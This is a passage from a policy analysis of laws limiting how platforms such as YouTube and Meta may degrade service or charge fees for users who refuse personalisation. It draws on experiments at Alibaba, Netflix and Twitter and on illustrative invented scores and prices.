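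Switching off history also has effects outside YouTube. EDRi reports that the account setup screen warns of worse recommendations in other Google products, including for articles and apps. Someone who wants a different YouTube home page therefore has to accept worse recommendations in services she may have been happy with. The missing data affect those services only because Google uses one setting for all of them.

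Google disputes the overall picture. In The Brussels Times' *YouTube accused in EU of having 'manipulative' homepage*, a YouTube spokesperson said that users have "clear, accessible and meaningful" controls and can get recommendations without profiling through topic channels, the Subscriptions tab and Channels pages. An alternative elsewhere in the app does reduce the loss, and someone who follows many channels may do quite well with the Subscriptions tab. But that tab is little help to people who want to find new channels, and the reply does not explain why the home page has to be empty. EDRi (2026) wants regulators to order an option that "serves as a genuine replacement for the default option".

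The European Commission told the newspaper that it was aware of the complaint and in regular contact with the Belgian regulator. EDRi expected Belgium to pass the case to the Irish media regulator, because Google's European headquarters are in Ireland. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a decision.

### Rules in California, New York and China

Other places also limit what companies may do to people who withhold data, but they excuse different things.

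Section 1798.125 of California's Civil Code, part of the state's consumer privacy law, prohibits businesses from discriminating against people for using their rights under that law. A business may not deny them goods or services, charge them different prices, give them a different level or quality of service, or suggest that it will do so. But the section permits a difference in price or quality that is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. The business may also offer financial incentives for data if people opt in and the terms are not unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious.

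Under Recital 37, a European gatekeeper has to show that it could not provide a better service without the data, while California's exception lets a business justify a worse service by what the data are worth to it. The more a company profits from monitoring people, the more freedom it therefore has to penalise them for refusing. A company that earns a lot from Lena's viewing history, for example, has more freedom to give her a worse service after she deletes it, even if it could easily provide a better one.

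The Californian rule also protects only people who use a right in the law, such as the right to have their data deleted or to stop a business from selling it. The law gives no general right to stop a video app from ranking its own feed with viewing history collected in the app, so the rule offers little protection to a person who wants only that.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds" for people under 18. It defines these as feeds that select or rank users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as posts from creators the viewer has asked to see. A platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed. If it is not allowed to show the feed, it may not withhold, degrade or raise the price of any product, service or feature for that reason, except as necessary to comply with the Act.

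This is close to the best-possible reading. The Act excuses the loss caused by removing the prohibited personalisation, because a platform has to remove it, but compliance does not require removing a teenager's search or messages. The Act differs from the European rules in that a parent makes the decision. A fifteen-year-old does not have to refuse the personalised feed, because it stays off until a parent agrees to it.

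Under Article 16 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a company may not refuse to provide a product or service because a person has withheld or withdrawn consent, unless it needs the data to provide it. This protects people from losing access but sets no standard for the service they get, so a company could keep Lena's account open and give her an almost useless feed without breaching the article's wording. Under Article 24, companies that use automated decisions to push information or marketing to people must offer an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The article sets no quality standard for that option either.

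The laws give different results for the invented app, which scores 80 with Lena's data. It could score up to 70 without her data, but the version it offers her without it scores 40. The table assumes that each law applies to her refusal.

| Rule | Loss it excuses | Result for the 40-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU, DMA Recital 37 | Direct consequence of not having the data | 10 points excused, 30 not |
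| California, section 1798.125 | Reasonably related to the data's value to the business | Depends on what her data are worth |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Necessary to comply with the Act | 10 points excused, 30 not |
| China, Article 16 | Any loss of quality, if she can still use the service | All 40 points permitted |

Fees complicate the comparison because a company might offer a good service to people who refuse but charge them for it. California's rule treats price and quality alike, but *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* reports that the European Commission regards a subscription fee as a condition of access, so the DMA's allowance for lower quality does not cover it.

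### When personalisation is the service

Some services seem to have nothing left to offer without the user's data. For example, an app's only function might be to make a playlist every Monday from the songs its user played the week before. If she refuses to share what she played, the best it can do is list popular songs, so requiring it to serve her equally well would make no sense.

This is a good objection to the equal-quality reading. On the best-possible reading, the app's score might fall from 80 to 15, but the whole 65-point drop would be unavoidable, and the company would only have to give her the list of popular songs. In an extreme case where nothing useful remains, it would not have to give her anything.

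Any company could describe its service this way. A video app could call itself "a personalised entertainment experience" and claim that people who refuse profiling have refused the product. That description should not settle the matter, because Lena's app also stores, plays and searches videos and lets her follow the people who make them, all of which work without a profile. The Court of Justice was similarly unconvinced that personalised content was necessary for a social network.

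The DMA leaves gatekeepers even less room for this argument. In their draft guidelines, the EDPB and European Commission say that gatekeepers must offer an equivalent alternative "instead of leaving end users only with the option of not using the service". Gatekeepers would usually still have something to offer, because Article 5(2) concerns data from other services and other companies. A gatekeeper's playlist app could still use what Lena plays in that app, if it has a legal ground under the GDPR.

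### Comparing quality without an agreed scale

The scores were invented, and in practice there is no agreed way to measure the quality of a feed. A company can therefore choose whichever measure makes refusal look harmful. In *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), Meta reports that less personalised advertisements led to 70% fewer "onsite conversions" and 61% fewer "offsite conversions" than personalised ones. Conversions are actions that advertisers want, such as purchases. Meta also says that the Commission's decision creates "a degraded user experience". But the figures show that advertisers got less for their money, and a user who bought less may be worse off, better off or about the same.

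Time spent in the app has the same problem. If Lena spends 40 minutes a day on the personalised feed and 25 on the alternative, the company may conclude that the alternative is worse, even though she may have refused profiling to spend less time in the app.

Many avoidable losses can be found without a score. Anyone can notice a blank home page or missing subtitles, and then ask whether the missing part could work without the data. Comparing two versions of the alternative is also easier than scoring each one. If most people who refuse profiling prefer a page of popular videos to an empty page, the company could have done better.

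It is harder to judge whether the ranking is worse. People will disagree about whether a non-profiling feed should show the day's most-viewed videos or those that the largest share of viewers finish, and a regulator has no obvious reason to impose its own preference. It could instead compare the company's work on this feed with its work on the main one. If the company surveys people about their personalised recommendations and tests every change, but has never tested the alternative, the alternative is probably worse than it needs to be. The company should have to produce the evidence, because only it can run these tests. Article 8(1) of the DMA already requires gatekeepers to demonstrate that they comply.

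An average can also hide large differences between users. Someone who likes popular music videos may hardly notice that personalisation is off, while someone who watches repairs of antique clocks may find nothing of interest. The company has failed the second viewer if it could easily have offered a choice of topics and didn't. A poor feed alone doesn't show this, because the company may have no way of knowing about the viewer's interest in clocks.

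### Making the service worse for everyone

If a rule compares two groups of users, a company can narrow the gap by making the better service worse. The company in the invented example could cut the personalised service from 80 to 45 and leave the alternative at 40. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 5, and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

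The company would have come much closer to compliance on the equal-quality reading but gained nothing on the best-possible reading, because it could still build an alternative that scores 70, so the avoidable loss is still 30. Recital 37 is less clear, because it compares the alternative with "the service provided to the end users who provide consent", and a company that had worsened both services could argue that they were now nearly the same.

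Few companies would deliberately worsen the service for everyone, because that would drive away the people who agreed to profiling, who bring in most of the money. Removing functions that matter mainly to people who refuse, such as a tab that shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, would cost less and is more likely. The company would formally have treated everyone alike, but people without personalisation might lose the best part of the app, while most people who use the personalised feed would not miss the tab.

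Article 13(4) of the DMA offers some protection because it prohibits any behaviour, including technical and commercial behaviour, that undermines effective compliance. A regulator would look at who used the tab and when the company removed it. If people who had refused profiling relied on the tab and the company dropped it shortly after having to offer them an alternative, the removal looks like a way around the rule. If the tab was expensive to run and hardly anyone used it, even among people who had refused, the company may have had a good reason to close it.

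## How much recommendations lose without personal data

The scores for Lena's app were invented, but several companies have tested recommendations without personalisation on real users. In one test, sales from a shopping app's home page fell by four-fifths. In another, users liked the political posts in a time-ordered feed at least as much as those an algorithm had picked for them. Much of the difference arises because the first test measured sales and the second measured how much users liked the posts.

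### The Alibaba experiment

On an ordinary day in summer 2019, the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on some customers' home pages. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* that the recommendations became concentrated on fewer products and that clicks and sales fell sharply. The experiment covered 555,800 customers. About half lost their personalised home page and the rest kept it, according to a 2023 summary with the same title from USC Marshall, the business school where Sun was a professor.

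For customers whose personal data was withheld, the algorithm could still use information about products and sellers, but not the customer's demographics or past browsing, clicks and purchases. In practice, it ranked products by popularity. Yuan, Chen and colleagues analysed the same experiment in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* and found that 1,000 products received almost 90% of the views on these customers' home pages, on a platform with two billion listings.

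Customers with personalised home pages clicked on 4.5% of the products they saw there, and those without them clicked on 1.1%, a drop of about 75%. The detailed figures show that the value of purchases made through the home-page recommendations fell by 81%, though USC Marshall describes this as a decline in purchases generally. Customers could also use the search bar, which the experiment did not change, and those without personalisation used it more.

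| Average per customer | Home page: with data → without | Search: with data → without | Change in the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | 116.9 → 77.9 | 120.1 → 128.6 | −13% |
| Clicks | 5.28 → 0.87 | 4.94 → 5.25 | −40% |
| Orders | 0.022 → 0.003 | 0.106 → 0.114 | −9% |
| Sales value | 1.36 → 0.26 | 9.11 → 9.69 | −5% |

The home page produced only 13% of the sales made through these two channels, so losing most of its sales reduced the combined total by about 5%. Given the margin of error on search sales, the overall change could plausibly be anywhere from an 11% fall to a 1% rise.

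A customer who refused personalisation everywhere might lose more than this, because search also uses some personal data, though less than recommendations do. The experiment also lasted only a day. Over several months, customers might get better at searching, or give up and shop elsewhere.

### A home page full of furniture and groceries

Judging by the figures Yuan and colleagues report, the home page Alibaba showed without personal data was far from the best it could have offered, so some of the 81% drop in home-page sales was probably avoidable. Yuan and colleagues write instead that without personal data, a platform can do no better than recommend popular products that suit the average customer, which would make the whole drop unavoidable.

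Customers without personalisation saw an average of 78 products on the home page, and about 65 of them were furniture or groceries. These are broad categories that include pillows, tableware and garbage bags. Customers with personalisation saw about 15 such products out of 117. Yet furniture or groceries had been the most-clicked category in the previous month for only about one customer in ten. Without personalisation, the number of clothing products per customer fell from 42 to fewer than 4.

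A long page need not contain only the most popular kinds of product, even if the most popular product may be the best guess when there is room for only one. Suppose 60% of visitors want something for the house and 40% want clothes. A shop that fills all ten places on its page with household goods offers nothing to the 40% who want clothes. If it gives six places to household goods and four to clothes, it offers something to everyone without knowing anything about any particular visitor. Alibaba could have reserved places for each category with little difficulty, or let customers pick a category themselves.

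Some of the 81% was avoidable, though the experiment can't show how much. It compared full personalisation with one crude substitute, the same algorithm with its personal inputs removed. A team that had spent years improving a home page for people who refuse personalisation would probably have built something better.

Without personal data, most customers saw far fewer products from their favourite category on the home page. They viewed about 10% more products from that category through search, and typed longer, more specific queries. They did not search more in categories that had interested them less. Searching can therefore recover some of the loss for customers who know what they want, but it does little for those who would have come across an appealing product by chance.

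The home page also influenced what people wanted. Customers who saw more than four times as many groceries and household goods there then viewed 26% more of them through search. The increase included people who had shown little interest in these categories before. Sales are therefore an imperfect measure of how well a shop serves its customers, because they partly reflect this influence.

USC Marshall reports that purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns. Experienced customers adapted better, perhaps because they knew how to find things themselves. The near-disappearance of clothes may partly explain the result for women, since women buy most women's clothing. Among sellers, small merchants with unusual products lost the most, while large, well-known ones were barely affected. Sellers' losses matter to economic policy, but they are not a detriment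 to the customer who refused.

### What Netflix would lose

Recommendations account for about 80% of the hours people watch on Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). Viewing would not necessarily fall by 80% if Netflix stopped personalising them, because people could search for a programme, continue a series they had already started, or choose from a less well-matched page.

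Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much viewing would actually disappear. The researchers, who worked for Netflix, used 35 days of data from about two million American subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. Their model gives each title an appeal score for each viewer on each day:

Appeal = fit with what the viewer has watched before + bonus if Netflix recommends the title + random variation

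A viewer is more likely to choose a title the more its appeal exceeds that of the other titles and of watching nothing. The researchers then changed which titles got the bonus and calculated how often people would still watch something. Matrix factorisation, in the last row of the table below, is a simpler form of personalisation that Netflix used about ten years earlier. It is based on patterns in who watched which titles.

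| Replacement for current recommendations | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

These figures come from simulations, not from taking personalisation away from real users. In a separate five-week experiment, Netflix showed eight groups of about a million users more of some kinds of title and fewer of others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch, so it seems to describe substitution fairly well. Predicting the effect of removing personalisation altogether is a bigger extrapolation. Zielnicki and colleagues think the simulated figures are probably too low, because people who kept getting poor recommendations would learn to ignore them.

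The 12% is closer to what Netflix would lose if a viewer let it keep a record of what they had watched but not use it to predict their tastes. The simulated list of popular titles still left out anything the viewer had already seen, and the row for continuing unfinished programmes stayed in place. Both require that record, so the 12% doesn't measure the loss from refusing all data collection.

Another calculation in the same work helps explain why the loss is so much smaller than 80%. The researchers compared how likely people were to watch a title Netflix had recommended to them with how likely an average subscriber was to watch it without a recommendation. About half of the difference came from Netflix recommending titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 42% came from these people responding more strongly to the recommendation, and only 7% came from the general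 effect of displaying a title. Some viewing that starts from a recommendation would therefore have happened anyway.

Netflix is also an easy case for a popularity list because it has only 7,000 titles, all professionally made, and the hundred most popular will include something tolerable for most people. The task is harder for an app with billions of home-made videos or product listings, and the loss there could be much larger. Zielnicki and colleagues cite earlier studies of Google News, YouTube, Spotify and Wayfair, among others, that also found people consumed more when recommendations were personalised.

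The strongest argument against popularity lists is that they would concentrate viewing on a few hits, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding the results. If ten titles each have 10% of the viewing, the total is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one title has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the total is 0.325. Recommending the same popular titles to everyone would raise this measure by 42.5%. In this model, titles of middling popularity gain the most from being matched to the right viewers.

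This measures variety across all subscribers, though, and an individual's experience could differ. If everyone saw the same list of a hundred hits, variety across the service would be low, but Lena might find more genres on that list than on a page built around the crime dramas she watched last month. The furniture and groceries on Alibaba's home page show that an unpersonalised list can also be monotonous for the individual. How varied the list is for her depends largely on how the company compiles it.

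### Feeds in time order

Social networks can also show the newest posts first, because their users choose accounts to follow. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in this order and left others with the usual algorithm. The experiment lasted three months, with 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

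*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) found that people with the time-ordered feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. This was clearly a loss for Meta, and users who wanted to scroll less may have gained nothing if they just moved to TikTok.

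People with the time-ordered feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, political content rose by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by about 69%. But Facebook users also saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs, and more posts from politically moderate sources. The changes did not significantly affect users' political knowledge, views on issues or feelings about the other party.

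The comparison was with Meta's algorithm as it ran in those three months. A company that gave less weight to reliable sources might have an algorithmic feed no better than the time-ordered one. Meta could also have avoided part of the rise in untrustworthy content by moving sources that regularly publish false stories down everyone's feed. A source's record is the same for every reader, so this would not have required profiling, although the feed would no longer have been in strict time order.

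*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a smaller test on X with a similar result. Each participant used the algorithmic timeline for one week and the chronological timeline for another. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but of higher quality.

The order of a feed can affect people's attitudes when it changes how much hostile content, rather than unreliable content, they see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports two experiments that changed how much partisan hostility appeared in the feeds of 1,256 X users over ten days. One experiment, with 727 participants, reduced the hostility, and the other, with 529, increased it. As the title states, this altered affective polarisation, which is people's dislike of those on the other political side.

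Guess and colleagues found no such change, perhaps because switching to time order altered many kinds of content at once and some of the effects cancelled out. The X experiment deliberately changed one kind of content and left personalisation on, which suggests that a company can deal with hostility separately from profiling. Software can judge whether a post is hostile from the post alone, so the same adjustment could work in a feed for people who refuse profiling.

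### Engagement and satisfaction

Most of these figures measure engagement, such as clicking, watching, buying and staying, rather than satisfaction, which is how people judge what they got. The two often go together, since people tend to click on things they like. But people also click on things that annoy them and keep scrolling when they wish they had stopped, so high engagement doesn't always mean high satisfaction.

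Companies train personalised feeds to increase engagement, so using engagement to compare them with an alternative favours the personalised feed. The alternative could easily score lower even if people found it calmer and more useful.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter (now X) users said they wanted to see with what the algorithm predicted from behavioural signals. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from the personalised timelines of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

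Twitter's algorithm chose more emotional tweets and more tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and these made readers feel worse about that side. People did not prefer the political tweets it chose to the newest ones. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The non-profiling feed was therefore worse when measured by time spent, though it was at least as good at giving people what they said they wanted from political tweets.

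The result is good evidence that more engagement does not guarantee that people get more of what they want. It doesn't show that people would prefer a time-ordered feed overall, because it covers ten tweets from each timeline and the finding about preferences concerns political tweets, which many people rarely see. X has also changed its ranking since the study.

Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers reported more of all four emotions. How people feel after reading a few tweets is very weak evidence of how they feel after a month of using the app. A drop in time spent doesn't measure their well-being either.

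Asking people what they want has problems too. Their answers may not match what they later choose, and they may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Companies also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes satisfaction harder to predict. Still, Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. When the researchers reordered tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility but may have contained more content that agreed with the reader's existing views, so satisfying users may conflict with showing them a range of opinions.

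In one Netflix experiment, engagement and satisfaction mostly moved together. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on an old version of its recommendations while others got every improvement as it came out. Aridor and colleagues compared the two groups, which totalled more than 8.5 million people. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment tested the effect of improving personalisation, not removing it.

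People with the improved version watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles that got a thumbs-up fell slightly, and the average title was about as good a match as before. The most likely explanation is that people watched what they would have watched anyway, plus a few programmes they liked a little less. This benefits people who want more to watch, but it may not benefit those who already think they watch too much, even though they liked most of the extra programmes.

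Neither measure is therefore enough on its own to judge whether a service meets the no-degradation requirement. A company that reports that people who refuse profiling click less should also have to report whether they found what they were looking for and whether they are happy with the feed. Zielnicki and colleagues treat engagement as a sign of the value of recommendations to Netflix, and decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

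### People who choose to opt out

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers or companies decided who would lose personalisation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the feed. If researchers compared people who had opted out with people who hadn't, they couldn't tell whether the feed caused a difference or the groups already differed. People who opt out may, for example, be more worried about privacy or have used the app less to begin with.

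*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes a long-running experiment in which Twitter, from June 2016, randomly placed 1% of accounts in a control group without the algorithm and 4% in a comparison group with it. People in the comparison group could temporarily switch the algorithm off, but the researchers still counted them as having it to keep the comparison fair. Moving them to the control group would have mixed people who had chosen a time-ordered feed with people who had been given one by chance. The results therefore measure the effect of giving people an algorithmic feed they can switch off, without a separate measure for those who do.

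Randomized experiments measure the average effect over everyone assigned to a feed, and people who opt out are unlikely to be average. Suppose 100 people try a non-profiling feed. Ninety become less satisfied by 10 points, and ten become more satisfied by 20. Average satisfaction falls by 7 points, so a company could truthfully report that the feed makes users less satisfied. But if only those ten people opt out, everyone who uses the feed is more satisfied with it.

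The opposite error is also possible. Lena's neighbour may love videos about repairing antique clocks but refuse profiling because he doesn't want a company to keep a record of his habits. His recommendations may suffer far more than the average user's, and he may still think opting out is worthwhile. His choice shows that he preferred the less personalised feed together with the added privacy, so the company can't use it as evidence that the feed served him well.

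People who switch deliberately also behave differently from people whose feed is changed for them. They may follow more accounts, learn to use search or set up lists, all of which improve a non-profiling feed. Someone placed in an experiment for a day has little reason to do any of this. When only a few people lose personalisation, everyone else carries on as before. If millions opted out, sellers and creators would respond, perhaps by posting more often to stay at the top of time-ordered feeds, and companies would have more reason to improve the non-profiling feed.

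Researchers can better estimate how opting out affects people who choose it by randomising who is invited to opt out, instead of who gets which feed. Suppose a company shows half its users a clear message about the non-profiling option. In that half, 12% opt out, compared with 2% in the other half, and average satisfaction is 0.3 points higher. The message caused an extra 10% of users to switch, so their average gain is about 0.3 ÷ 0.10 = 3 points. This calculation works only if the message affects satisfaction solely by getting people to switch. The estimate also applies only to people who switched because of the message, who may differ from those who would have looked for the setting themselves.

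The no-degradation requirement calls for a simpler test. A company could randomly give some of the people who have already opted out an improved non-profiling feed, such as one with a fair mix of categories, while the rest keep the existing one. It would not have to profile anyone or persuade anyone to change their mind. If people with the improved feed found more of what they wanted, the company would know that some of the loss it had blamed on missing data was avoidable.

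## Whether a platform may charge people who refuse

A company could run a good service without a user's data and then charge the user for it. Under the model called "consent or pay", people either use a service free and let the company target advertisements with their data, or pay a subscription to keep their data out of advertising. Meta has offered a version of this model to Facebook and Instagram users in the EU since November 2023, and the leading cases concern its offer.

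Those cases are about advertising, not about how a company curates the feed. Subscribers stop seeing advertisements, but Meta still personalises the posts and videos they see. In the public summary of its compliance report, Meta (2026) presents this as a merit because it avoids degrading the service. Lena could therefore pay every month and still have a feed built on predictions about her.

### From a court's remark to a €200 million fine

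In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. In the resulting case, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice remarked in July 2023 that a company may offer the equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court did not explain when a fee is necessary or how large a fee is appropriate.

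Meta launched its subscription four months later. That same month, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, and 19 of its members complained to consumer protection authorities. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) describes the changes Meta has made since.

In April 2024, the EDPB issued an opinion on consent or pay at large online platforms. The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, describes the board as insisting that offering users only a choice between consent and payment is likely to be coercive on such platforms, because they have so much power over their users. Meta challenged the opinion in the General Court and lost because the court affirmed that EDPB opinions are not binding, according to the minutes of a meeting of regulators, the European Commission's *Digital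 Markets Act Data related obligations sub-group to the High-Level Group* (2025).

In April 2025 the Commission decided that Meta had breached the DMA's rule on combining personal data, Article 5(2), between March and November 2024. It fined Meta €200 million and gave it 60 days to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse. The fine was far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, which *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* puts at €15.2 billion.

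By then Meta had changed its offer. In November 2024 it lowered the subscription price and added a free version with "less personalised ads", which the decision did not assess. It made minor changes in June 2025, when the Commission warned it of possible daily fines, according to RTÉ. In December 2025 Meta committed to changing how it presents the choice, starting in January 2026. The Commission called this "a very good step forward", according to The Current, and said it would collect evidence on the effects of the new model and how many people used it.

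Adults in the EU now choose first between paying and seeing advertisements. Those who accept advertisements then choose between personalised and less personalised ones. BEUC still considers this unlawful and has asked the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments.

Meta has also appealed against the fine. MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) reports Meta's claims that the Commission misjudged the subscription and misread the 2023 judgment. The appeal still appears to be undecided in early December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have ruled on the current model. In a separate case in June 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's designation as a gatekeeper for its Marketplace service, according to a press release from the European Union's courts.

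### Why the Commission treats a fee differently from lower quality

The DMA's exception for lower quality caused by missing data did not obviously apply, since Meta's subscribers had the same feed without advertisements. The Commission objected to what people had to do to get the version without advertisements. Barczentewicz explains in *Discussing the European Commission’s Meta (“pay or consent”) decision with Eric Seufert* that the subscription required a monthly payment and access to online payment systems, while the version with advertisements required one click. The Commission regards these as different "conditions of access", so it did not consider the two versions equivalent, however similar they were to use.

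A gatekeeper that offers its service free to people who consent must therefore also offer the alternative free. This does not give users a right to a free service. If Meta charged people who consent €5 a month, then under the same reasoning it could charge people who refuse €5 a month too.

When advertisements earn less because users withhold data, the company decides how to respond. It could show more advertisements, cut its costs or accept a lower profit instead of charging a fee. A gatekeeper might argue that the missing data still causes the fee because it has to replace the money, but the fee depends on that decision. If Lena withholds her viewing history, the company loses the predictions made from it whatever it decides, which is why the recital's exception fits the lost predictions and not the fee.

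Meta replies that the Court of Justice has already accepted a fee, in a judgment about the same Meta advertising business. Barczentewicz adds that neither Article 5(2) nor the recitals explicitly require the alternative to be free. The Commission answers that the DMA requires both valid consent as the GDPR defines it, which the court considered in 2023, and a "specific choice" of an equivalent alternative, a condition found only in the DMA.

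This answer explains why the 2023 judgment does not settle the case, but Meta still has a good argument. The court called the alternative "equivalent" while allowing a fee for it, so at least in that judgment a service could cost money and still be equivalent. The General Court may have to decide whether "equivalent" means something different in the DMA, which legislators adopted ten months before the judgment. Even if Meta wins that point, the Commission also found that users had not consented freely.

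In October 2025 the EDPB and the Commission published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact, which adopt the Commission's reading. Under the draft, the alternative for users who refuse consent should not differ in "performance, experience and conditions of access", and if the main service is free of monetary charge, the alternative should "in principle" be free too. The draft does not say what exceptions "in principle" allows. It gives the Commission sole responsibility for interpreting the DMA, so on price it mostly restates the view that Meta is contesting in court. It is unclear whether a final version has been published.

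The phrase "monetary charge" avoids another dispute, over whether the version with advertisements is free. BEUC thinks Meta misleads people by calling it free, because Meta profits from their data. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether advertising a service as free in these circumstances is misleading. If the answer is yes, Meta could argue that neither of its original options was free, though only one charged money.

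### A fee that replaces revenue and a fee that deters

Suppose 1,000 people use Lena's app, and targeted advertising earns the company an average of €4 a month per person. The company now has to let people refuse. The table compares three sets of terms, using invented numbers and assuming that nobody leaves the app.

| Terms for people who refuse | People who refuse | Total monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
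| €4 a month, no advertisements | 100 | €4,000 |
| €12 a month, no advertisements | 10 | €4,080 |
| Free, with advertisements that don't use personal data and earn €2.50 per person | 300 | €3,550 |

With a €4 fee, the company earns the same whether people agree or refuse. Raising the fee to €12 increases revenue by only 2%, but 90 people who would have refused at €4 now agree. The company gets their data, which it can also use to improve its predictions about other people. It may therefore prefer the higher fee even though almost nobody pays it.

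If any fee is appropriate, the €4 one is easier to justify. But the average may understate what subscribers would have earned the company, because people who can afford to avoid advertisements may be the people advertisers pay most to reach. If the 100 subscribers had each brought in €7 a month, a €4 fee would leave the company €300 a month worse off. It could avoid this loss by charging each person what their own data earns, but it would have to profile them to set the price.

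The company should also leave out revenue it had no right to earn when it sets the fee. If €1 of the €4 comes from using more data than *Schrems v Meta* allows, a fee that replaces only the lawful revenue would be €3.

Meta charges €5.99 a month for one account on the web and €7.99 in its phone apps, where it passes on Apple's and Google's charges. A second account adds €4 on the web or €5 in the apps. Subscribing for both Facebook and Instagram on a phone costs €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year. Meta considers these prices consistent with a free choice. Whether they are closer to the €4 fee or the €12 fee in the example depends on how much Meta earns from advertising to each European user, and how much of that it would lose if the user subscribed.

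### Who should bear the cost of refusing

Even a fee that only replaces lost revenue makes privacy easier for richer people to buy. Four adults sharing a home would pay about €624 a year to subscribe for both apps on their phones, which is a minor expense for some households and a week's rent for others. European law treats data protection as a fundamental right, but a right that requires a monthly fee is worth less to people who struggle to pay it.

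Many of the people whom targeted advertising can harm most would also remain in the system. Advertisements for expensive loans are more dangerous to someone short of money, and a recovering gambler with debts might be unable to afford the subscription that would stop casinos from targeting him.

Defenders of "consent or pay" can point out that people with little money gain most from services funded by advertising. If regulators forbid a fee for refusing, a company might start charging everyone, and the poorest users would lose access. This objection is much weaker if the company can cover its costs with advertisements that don't depend on users' profiles.

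People on the other side complain that those who refuse are using a service funded by other people's data. If Lena neither subscribes nor accepts targeted advertisements, the €4 from her neighbour helps to pay for her videos. Meta similarly argues that it deserves fair compensation, and that nobody expects telephone, broadband or news companies to work for free. The comparison is not very close, because a broadband company normally charges all its customers instead of waiving the bill for those who let it monitor them.

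How much Lena takes from others depends on what she still contributes. In the example, advertisements that don't use personal data earn €2.50 a month from her. If serving her costs €1, those advertisements more than cover it, and the remaining €1.50 of the €4 is profit the company has forgone. Since she is willing to see advertisements, the argument could justify charging her at most that €1.50, not the full €4. Companies also routinely accept such differences. Someone who opens the app once a week, or never buys anything advertised there, brings in less than other users and pays nothing extra.

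The argument gets stronger as more people refuse. If 900 of the 1,000 users chose the free alternative, revenue would fall by about a third, to €2,650. The company would still be profitable if each user cost €1 to serve, but not if each cost €3. The DMA addresses this in Article 9(1), which lets the Commission suspend an obligation if exceptional circumstances beyond a gatekeeper's control threaten the viability of its business in the EU. In the Commission's view, the DMA does not otherwise protect gatekeepers' earlier profits. *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* objects that this turns gatekeepers into something close to public utilities and ignores the small businesses that rely on targeted advertisements to find customers. Those businesses may well lose money, which is a reason to count the rule's costs carefully, but their losses don't make a paid service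 equivalent to a free one.

### Advertisements matched to the page

Contextual advertising matches an advertisement to the content on the screen rather than the viewer. For example, a flour company might pay to appear beside a bread tutorial. This gives users a third option besides consenting and paying, and Barczentewicz reports that the EDPB suggested it as a way to fund a free alternative.

Meta's less personalised advertisements are partly contextual. They use the content a person is viewing, but also the person's age, gender, location, device information and responses to earlier advertisements. Meta says this is almost 90% less data than personalised advertisements use. But the amount of data is a poor guide to privacy, because a few facts about someone can reveal more than a long record of what they scrolled past.

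Meta also reports that people close these advertisements almost 800% more often for reasons such as "irrelevant" or "repetitive". That means nearly nine times as many closures, but Meta doesn't give the starting rate. If people had closed one advertisement in a thousand, they would now close only about nine. A company may also be able to avoid some of the repetition by limiting how often it shows the same advertisement. To do this, it needs a short record of what it has already shown, but it doesn't need to predict anyone's interests.

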